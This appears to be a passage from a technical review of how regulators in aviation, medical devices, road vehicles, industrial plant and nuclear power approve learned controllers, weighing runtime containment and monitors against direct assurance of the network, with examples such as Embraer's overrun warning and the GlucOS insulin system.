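Aviation already allows a lower level of assurance for one part of a system when another part provides protection. Under ARP4754, the usual guidance for developing aircraft systems, if a catastrophe would require two independent parts to fail, developers can assign level A to one part and level B or C to the other, or level B to both. To do this, they must show that no shared mistake in the requirements or design could defeat both parts.

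F3269 goes further by requiring no assurance of the monitored function. This difference matters for learned components because researchers have proposed ways for a network to reach level C. A level C network with an independent level A monitor would fit the conventional rule, but a network with no assurance would require the regulator to accept a new rule.

EASA's latest concept paper, from June 2026, offers another way to lower a system's required assurance level. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's opening chapters, a dedicated EASA board could reduce the level by one for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures and could not take a system below a set minimum.

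Developers would qualify for this reduction only if the system provided a safety benefit; a monitor alone would not be enough. For example, a learned warning system might prevent ten accidents for every one it caused. Conventional assessment covers only the accidents the system could cause, so it may require so much evidence that nobody builds the system. The proposal would also count the accidents prevented, but estimating their number requires good data on how crews respond to the warnings.

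The same post describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In one, a remote person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In the other, an independent oversight system does the monitoring that a human would otherwise do. The second kind resembles a runtime monitor, but here it adds to the developer's duties, and the learned component still needs assurance.

### The state of the rules

EASA's concept papers are non-binding guidance, but the agency has already applied them to individual certification projects through special conditions. It published its AI roadmap in May 2023 and guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024.

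EASA published its first rulemaking proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. According to AVweb, it covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. AVweb reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet replied to them. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

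Proposed Issue 03, the concept paper of June 2026, extends the guidance to Level 3. It also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge (EASA, 2026). The person responsible may be remote or absent during the operation (EASA, 2026). Comments were due by 12 August. Reinforcement learning matters for control because it can produce a controller without labelled examples of correct commands. Learning assurance then has no labelled data set to examine, so developers must justify the simulator and the rewards instead.

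SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to give manufacturers and regulators a common process for developing learned components. The drafts have concentrated on networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. That scope would suit a camera-based runway detector better than a controller trained by trial and error.

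The FAA has published less detailed guidance. Its "Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance" (2024) calls for introducing AI gradually within the existing certification system, starting where the risk is low. It also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. The distinction is important because a certificate covers a known design. If a network changed during every flight, the regulator would have to approve the learning process and its limits, or rely on containment as in the F3269 autopilot example.

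More recently, Military & Aerospace Electronics described the FAA and EASA as adapting established safety principles to AI instead of replacing their standards, with work on data quality, human oversight and monitoring in service. The FAA also deals with individual projects. According to Daedalean, which develops neural-network vision for aircraft, an FAA issue paper and an equivalent EASA document on the technology date from April 2022. Such documents record how an applicant and a regulator will handle a new technical question, but they are not approvals.

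### The first approvals

Regulators have begun with functions that warn pilots and cannot move the controls. In December 2025 ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation agency, announced a special condition for neural networks in connection with the approval of an Embraer system that warns of runway overruns. The networks are "frozen", meaning they no longer learn. Embraer chose neural networks because they calculate quickly and need little memory. Researchers used small networks to compress the ACAS Xu tables for similar reasons.

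Embraer's ROAAS system repeatedly estimates whether the aircraft can stop on the remaining runway. The calculation uses the aircraft's speed, mass, flap setting and braking ability and the condition of the runway, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d'Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026). An aircraft that touches down at 70 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1,225 metres to stop. At 77 m/s it needs 1,482 metres, or 2,965 metres if a slippery runway halves the braking. The crew can abandon the landing or, after touchdown, brake differently.

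*Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (Donald, 2026) reports that EASA approved Embraer's overrun warning for the E2 family of airliners in July 2026, after certification in Brazil. This is probably the system with the neural networks, although neither report on the European approval mentions them.

The restrictions make this an easy case. The inputs are mostly physical quantities, and the correct answer follows from known equations, so engineers can check the network's output against it. If the system misses a danger, the crew is still expected to judge the landing as it would without the system. A false warning may cause a needless second approach, which is routine but carries some risk. The approval is therefore good evidence that regulators can accept a neural network in an airliner, but weak evidence of how they would treat one that controls the aircraft.

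Traffic detection is harder because a network has to find other aircraft in camera images. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that one such system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment in service, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Whether it has been certified is unclear. Such forecasts have tended to slip. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that EASA's framework would allow a first Level 1 certification in 2025.

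Learned controllers have flown real aircraft, but under experimental rules. In December 2022 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began letting learned agents fly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In September 2023 the agents flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch the agents off at any time, but DARPA reported that they did not need to during the dogfights.

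The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Containment made this pace possible because the safety of each flight did not depend on a complete review of the latest agent. But permission for a test flight covers a planned exercise with specially trained pilots in airspace that the test team controls. An airliner's certificate has to cover thousands of ordinary flights a day, and airline pilots cannot stand by throughout every flight to disconnect an experimental controller.

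### Whether containment should be enough

Supporters of containment argue that requiring evidence about the network can itself lead to deaths. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of light aircraft, where an advanced autopilot could improve safety but conventional certification would be too difficult and expensive. Without it, pilots continue to fly with less help. If an assured monitor can prevent the harm the autopilot might do, demanding a full record of the autopilot's training may delay the benefit and add little protection.

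They can also argue that evidence about the protective parts is stronger. Engineers can prove that a switch works for every input, whereas a good data set supports only a statistical claim about a network.

EASA relies less on containment. It expects evidence about the data, the learning process and the model's performance in its operating domain, and insists that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. Evidence about the network is useful even if it has a monitor, because a monitor protects only against the hazards its designers included, as the partial result for criterion 14.3.3 illustrates. For tasks such as finding other aircraft in an image, engineers may also lack an independent measurement on which to base a monitor.

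The most general reason is that every recovery carries some risk, and there is no guaranteed limit on how often an unassured network will trigger a recovery. Suppose one in 100,000 recoveries on an airliner ends in a catastrophe, perhaps because the crew misunderstands what the aircraft is doing. To keep the rate below 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per hour, the network must trigger fewer than one recovery per 10,000 hours.

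Supporters reasonably answer that showing recoveries are rare takes much less evidence than fully assuring the network. Nagarajan and colleagues mention earlier research in which the complex function was not a complete black box and received partial credit for whatever assurance work its developers had done. In the airliner example, 30,000 hours without a recovery would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that recoveries are rare enough. A hundred aircraft flying ten hours a day could fly those hours in a month.

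Those hours are harder to obtain before approval. According to mefby, EASA's June 2026 paper would allow data from "shadow operations", in which a system runs in real conditions to gather experience before anyone relies on it. This works well for a warning system, because developers can compare its alerts with what happened. It is less informative for a controller, because another controller is flying the aircraft and keeps it out of situations that the network's own commands would have led to. The missing evidence has to come from simulation or test flights with a safety pilot.

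If the network on a cargo drone flying over empty fields triggers the backup once a week, the operator may lose a drone each time, but people on the ground remain safe as long as the protective parts work. Containment alone can therefore justify approving the drone, while an airliner also needs evidence that its network rarely triggers the backup.

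## Approval of medical devices, road vehicles and industrial plant

Regulators outside aviation face the same choice between containing a learned component and assuring it. The systems they approve differ mainly in what happens when the controller stops. A press comes to rest and a car can usually pull over, but a patient with type 1 diabetes still needs insulin.

### The insulin loop

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas stops making insulin, the hormone that lets the body absorb glucose from the blood. An automated insulin delivery system does part of the pancreas's work with a feedback loop: a sensor under the skin measures glucose every one to five minutes, an algorithm calculates an insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. The aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) for as much of the day as possible.

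According to *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024), too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days. A person whose blood glucose falls below 54 mg/dL may have a seizure or lose consciousness. Without insulin, acids build up in the blood, a condition called ketoacidosis. Pumps normally deliver only fast-acting insulin, so the body has no reserve, and ketoacidosis can begin within hours of an interruption. Stopping the pump is therefore a safe state only for a short time.

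The pump can add insulin but cannot take it back. Insulin that is already in the body and still has to act plays the same role as a car's braking distance. Let *G* be the glucose level, *I* the units of insulin still to act beyond the body's background need, and *S* the fall in glucose that one unit causes. If the person eats nothing, a simple safety envelope is

*h* = *G* − *S I* − 70 ≥ 0.

At *G* = 160 mg/dL, with *I* = 2 units and *S* = 40, glucose will fall to 80 and *h* is 10. But *S* varies between people and from day to day, for example with exercise. If *S* is actually 60, glucose will fall to 40 even if the pump stops at once. As in the wet road example, stopping comes too late. The remaining remedy is sugar, which requires somebody who is awake and notices the problem.

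The usual fallback is a basal rate, a slow background supply of insulin that the patient and doctor have chosen in advance. In GlucOS, an experimental system, each command sets the pump's rate for 30 minutes. If no new command arrives within that time, an ordinary pump returns to its basal rate without needing the sensor or the algorithm. Short interruptions are common. During six months of use by one person, 3.5 per cent of the system's calculation cycles failed. The cycles run every five minutes, so this is about ten failures a day.

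A basal rate does not cover meals. It can also be too high during exercise or when glucose is already low, and the pump should then pause instead. The choice between these two fallbacks depends on the glucose reading, but the system may need a fallback because the glucose sensor is faulty. In that case, the patient has to measure glucose with a finger prick and decide on the doses.

### Networks that imitate a proven algorithm

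Researchers at the University of Virginia have tested neural networks as the dosing algorithm in two small randomised crossover trials, in which every participant tries both treatments in random order.

The network in the first trial imitated the university's own conventional algorithm, which predicts glucose with a mathematical model and searches for the best dose. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, report that the researchers trained it on about 4.5 million simulated days of the original algorithm's operation. The network calculates a dose in 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 8.3 for the original. The researchers wanted a lighter algorithm because it could run on the pump itself, according to the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances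 Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024). The second network takes up 11 kilobytes, about a three-hundredth of the previous version's storage, and doses for meals without the patient announcing them.

| | Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas (2024) | Miniature network (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 adults | 6 adults |
| Setting | 20 hours per treatment in a hotel | 7 days per treatment in daily life |
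| Comparison | the algorithm it imitates | the participants' usual care |
| Time in range, network | 86% | 66.4% |
| Time in range, comparison | 87% | 63.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL, network | 1.88% | 1.6% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL, comparison | 1.79% | 0.9% |

Neither trial had a serious adverse event. In the second, participants spent about 23 minutes a day with glucose below 70 mg/dL using the network and 13 using their usual systems, but with only six people, this difference may well be due to chance. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) calls for larger trials.

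In trials of neural-network artificial pancreases, much of the protection came from human supervision. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* describes supervised hotel sessions. In the trial described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)*, participants spent about 36 hours in a hotel before a week at home with remote monitoring. The networks took over only the dose calculation and left the sensor and pump in place. Designers of such systems have also long placed a separate safety module beneath the algorithm. The module reduces a proposed dose if it predicts low glucose but does not increase a dose that is too small, so it guards against low glucose, the faster hazard, but not against high glucose.

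The trials provide very little evidence about rare events. Fifteen people used the system for 20 hours each. By the rule for failure-free tests, those 300 hours without a serious event show with 95 per cent confidence only that such events happen less than once per 100 hours, or fewer than about 88 times a year. The six adults' combined 42 days lower this limit to about 26 a year. To show that patients suffer fewer than one such event in ten years, researchers would need 30 patient-years without any, for example 90 people for four months each. UVA Health's *Fully Closed Loop Study for Adults ages 18 and up* advertises a later four-month home trial of the same system.

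The better evidence is how closely the networks copy their originals. Given identical inputs, the first network's doses differed from the conventional algorithm's by 0.031 units an hour on average. For the second, 99 per cent of doses were within about 0.032 units of the original's, and none differed while glucose was below 70 mg/dL. If the system doses every five minutes, the other 1 per cent is about three doses a day, and an average cannot rule out one very large error. A proof could rule one out, and a verifier might be able to provide it by bounding the difference over the whole operating range, because these networks, like the ACAS Xu networks, are small and have a reference to match.

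Agreement with the original controller is evidence for the network only while the network is meant to imitate that controller. The Virginia team hopes that later versions will learn from the data of the person wearing the pump and of thousands of other users. A version that learned to dose better than the original would give different doses.

Training a network under safety constraints is not enough either. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight algorithms that learn insulin dosing under such constraints and examines the gap between their safety in training and on simulated patients with different physiology. As a remedy, it proposes a runtime shield that forecasts glucose and can work with any of the eight. However, the forecasts come from another learned model, which would also need assurance.

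### A small core around an untrusted network

GlucOS applies the transfer argument to insulin most directly. Venugopalan and colleagues assume that the network may be malicious and use a simple second model to limit what it can do. This model calculates how much insulin the patient needs now from recent readings and earlier doses, the same calculation patients do by hand. It takes 25 lines of formally verified code. The core compares the two models' doses over the past three hours. The network controls the pump while the difference stays within a limit. If the difference exceeds that limit, the core restricts the network's dose to the permitted range.

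The limit works in both directions and is based on the idea that every correct algorithm delivers the same total amount of insulin over a long enough period. The network may deliver insulin earlier because it predicts a meal, but it cannot keep delivering more.

To test this, the researchers sabotaged the network's doses in 21 simulated patients.

| Network's dose | Time in range without the core | Time in range with the core |
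|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 0% | 78% |
| One tenth of the correct dose | 23% | 74% |

The tenfold dose would probably have killed the patients without the core. With it, both results exceed the 70 per cent time in range that diabetes specialists recommend. The table is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because time in range does not show how much of the remaining time was spent at dangerously low glucose levels. The restriction only slightly reduces the performance of a well-behaved network. Simulated adults spent 92.9 per cent of the time in range with the restriction and 93.5 per cent without it, compared with 88.3 per cent for the simple model alone.

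The core also checks whether its model of the patient is still accurate. If measured glucose differs from the predicted level by more than 30 mg/dL, automatic dosing stops and the patient takes over. A car that detected a wet road from its first gentle braking would be making the same kind of check. In simulations with a wrong value of *S*, the glucose check raised time in range from 58 to 81 per cent. However, the simulations overstated how well the manual fallback works, because they assumed that patients would know their true sensitivity.

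The core has about 4,000 lines of code, a tenth of the size of Loop, a comparable open-source app. It inspects every insulin command before encrypting it and sending it to the pump, so most of another 70,000 lines, including the pump's driver, need not be trusted. If the driver drops a command to cancel a dose, the core sends the cancellation itself, because blocking commands alone could not prevent the resulting overdose.

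The system's safety depends on more than those four thousand lines of code. The researchers proved the critical functions correct in one programming language and then rewrote them in another, and they assume that the phone's operating system, the pump and the glucose sensor work. A sensor that reads too high would cause errors in the network, the simple model and the 30 mg/dL check at the same time.

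One person has used the system since November 2023. Time in range was 97.2 per cent in the first week with the network, compared with 96.4 per cent over the previous 67 days with the simple model alone. This difference is very small, and one week of data from one person could not establish even a larger one. A more useful figure is the 27 per cent of the time that the core replaced the network's command with the simple model's, which shows that it took a regular part in the treatment rather than acting only in rare emergencies.

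### What the FDA recommends for fallbacks

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust a treatment automatically, such as insulin systems, ventilators and anaesthesia machines. The guidance is not binding, but it describes what the US regulator expects in a manufacturer's application.

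It defines a fallback mode as the mode a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. Manufacturers should describe every fallback mode. For each automatic mode, they should also define entrance criteria (the information needed to start the mode) and exit criteria (the information the device gives the user when the mode ends). An insulin system might require a recent sensor reading before it starts an automatic mode, and report the last reading and the insulin still active when that mode ends. Switching modes must not disturb the treatment, and the user must be able to see which mode is running.

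The FDA adds that a protection suitable for one group of patients may not suit another, as the pacemakers' Safety Mode showed. It wants manufacturers to examine how the response varies between patients and within one patient over time, including the worst cases. Manufacturers should also analyse the interactions between loops that act on the same patient. For example, an anaesthetic also lowers blood pressure, so a device that deepens anaesthesia can trigger another that gives a drug to raise it.

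People are part of the fallback here too. The guidance warns that users of automatic devices may pay less attention, trust the device too much and lose the skill to take over. It therefore recommends that clinical studies record what users do when a fault puts the device into its fallback mode. The two Virginia trials were far too short to reveal a loss of skill.

The document contains little about machine learning. In it, the agency asks manufacturers to describe the model, its training and its data, and to explain how the patients in the data represent those who will use the device. It leaves anything more specific to individual discussions with manufacturers.

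### Retraining within approved limits

Manufacturers would rarely retrain a device's model if they had to apply again each time, so the FDA lets them submit a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their effect on safety and performance. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. Other changes may still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

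A narrow plan for an insulin network might allow new weights but not new inputs, and only if the new version passes the same tests as the old one. The transfer argument is a reason to give a manufacturer more freedom to change the network if the trusted core stays the same, because a core that limits the harm from a malicious network also limits the harm from a badly retrained one.

GlucOS gives some support to this, but the core cannot distinguish a mediocre network from a good one if both stay within its limits. Time in range stayed above 70 per cent with the sabotaged networks and reached 88 per cent with a correct one. A medical device has to be effective as well as safe, and a patient who spent years at the lower figure would have a higher risk of damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves.

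Retraining can also change how often the core has to act. Rodrigues and colleagues report that in a trial of PEPPER, an adaptive system that advises patients on mealtime doses, fixed safety limits changed a median of 5 per cent of its recommendations. If a new version raised such a figure to 30 per cent, the limits would still apply, but the patient would rely on them six times as often.

An unchanged core is therefore a good reason to widen the limits on how a network may change, but not to relax the tests of the changed network. A plan could let the manufacturer change the weights and even the architecture, provided that the core, sensor and patient group stay the same. Each new version would first calculate doses in the background while the old one treats the patient. The manufacturer would release it only if the core would have intervened no more often than it did with the old version.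 As with shadow operations in aviation, this test does not show the effects of the new version's own doses, so its first patients would still need close monitoring.

### Road vehicles

Some standards for automated cars prescribe a fallback, while others require the manufacturer to justify one. UL 4600, first published in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision, takes the second approach. It requires an assurance case that covers many listed topics, including machine learning, faults and departures from the operating domain. It does not specify where a car must stop, so the manufacturer has to argue that the chosen response is acceptable and then collect data in service to check the argument's assumptions. If one assumption is that cars seldom stop in a live lane, the operator has to count how often they do. Waymo's blackout shows why the operator should also count how often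 many cars stop at once.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the learned component rather than the whole car. It extends the standards for faults (ISO 26262) and for hazards that arise without a fault (ISO 21448) to AI, with requirements for data, training, testing and monitoring in service. Engineers derive the component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, so a monitor or a second sensor can reduce what the network must achieve, but they must show that the combination meets the vehicle's requirement. European aviation takes a similar approach, using containment to supplement evidence about the network.

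UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, prescribes the fallback for cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. The system asks the driver to take over and keeps driving while it waits. If the driver has not responded after ten seconds, it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, with the hazard lights on and normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the maximum since a 2022 amendment, the car covers 361 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 while it brakes, so its perception has to work for half a kilometre after the alert. In a severe failure the car may begin the manoeuvre at once, and it must still brake harder if a collision is imminent.

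A broader draft UN regulation covers automated driving in general. A working party agreed on the draft in January 2026, and the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations was due to vote on it in June. The draft combines both approaches by requiring the system to respond safely when it can no longer drive, and the manufacturer to present a safety case, pass an audit of its safety management and report on the vehicles in service.

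### Industrial plant

Industry has the longest experience of keeping complex controllers separate from simple safety functions. In a chemical plant, one system runs the process and another shuts it down if the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software from SIL 2 upwards, but it was not written with neural networks in mind. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, partly addresses this by classifying uses of AI according to their relation to the safety function.

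| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | part of the safety function | a camera system that stops a press when it detects a hand |
| B | used only to develop the safety function | a tool that writes code for the shutdown system |
| C | outside the safety function, but able to affect it | an optimiser that runs a reactor close to its pressure limit |
| D | outside it and unable to affect it | a forecast of electricity prices on a separate computer |

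The report also distinguishes technology that existing safety standards can handle, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. A large network at level A is the hardest case. The purpose of the transfer argument is to move the network to level C, where the safety claim depends on the shutdown system.

At level C, the network can still cause more accidents by creating more demands. If the shutdown system fails on one demand in 1,000 and the old controller caused one demand in ten years, an accident would happen about once in 10,000 years. An optimiser that runs closer to the limit to save energy might cause a demand every month. An accident would then happen about once in 83 years, even though the safety function is unchanged. IEC 61508 also applies different targets to functions that must act more than once a year.

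TR 5469 contains no requirements, as is usual for a technical report. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to provide requirements, guidance and examples.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from six other countries published guidance for plant operators on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. They recommend keeping a person involved in decisions, testing AI away from the live plant first, and making sure staff can bypass it and return to conventional control. They also say that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems. Like the FDA, they worry that operators will lose the skills they need when the AI fails, and a conventional fallback is of little use if staff can no longer run the plant by hand.

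Google's data centres are an early case of a learned controller in an industrial plant. In 2018 DeepMind reported that neural networks were directly controlling the cooling of several of them. Every five minutes, the networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose the best combination that satisfied a list of safety constraints. The local control system then checked the settings against its own constraints before applying them. The networks discarded settings whose predicted effects were too uncertain, and the operators could return to the conventional controls at any time. Energy savings rose from about 12 per cent to about 30 per cent in nine months as the networks collected more data.

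The data centre is a favourable case for containment. Its learned controller acts every five minutes, as the insulin pump does, but temperatures change slowly, a mistake mostly threatens equipment, and the data centre has a complete conventional controller that cooled it adequately for years. The constraints are simple limits on temperatures and pressures that ordinary instruments can measure. The operators accepted smaller savings in return for narrower limits. The results come from the company itself and concern energy, not how often the protection would fail.

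### Nuclear power

Control rods end a nuclear reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay still produces about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full-power heat output at first, so cooling has to continue. The safe state therefore includes a working means of removing heat, which some small designs provide without pumps.

In 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assessed how well its existing rules and guidance fit AI. According to *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026), the Commission expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles. In the assessment, its main concerns about learned components are changes in the data, opacity, rare inputs, and the lack of a reference for the correct output. In its proposed rule for microreactors, published in 2026, the Commission nevertheless anticipates autonomous operation, which could suit small reactors at remote sites.

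The two positions are compatible if a learned controller runs the reactor and a conventional system shuts it down and cools it. Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for a company that develops such a divided system, go further, saying that guidance in nuclear power, aviation and national security now requires this pattern. But their sources include a gap assessment, a proposed rule and several research papers, so it would be more accurate to say that the guidance points towards it. They also note that the main common-cause concern with digital reactor controls is a software fault shared by every identical copy. Four copies of one neural network would have the same weakness, even on reliable computers.

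### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies across industries and sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many that serve as safety components. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Cars and aircraft keep their own approval rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account.

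The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. It does not count a change as a substantial modification if the provider defined it in advance and it was part of the first assessment, an approach much like the FDA's change control plans. Under its human oversight provision, the people in charge must be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This suits a press, where the button can cut the power, better than an insulin pump, where it would have to switch off the network and leave the basal rate running.
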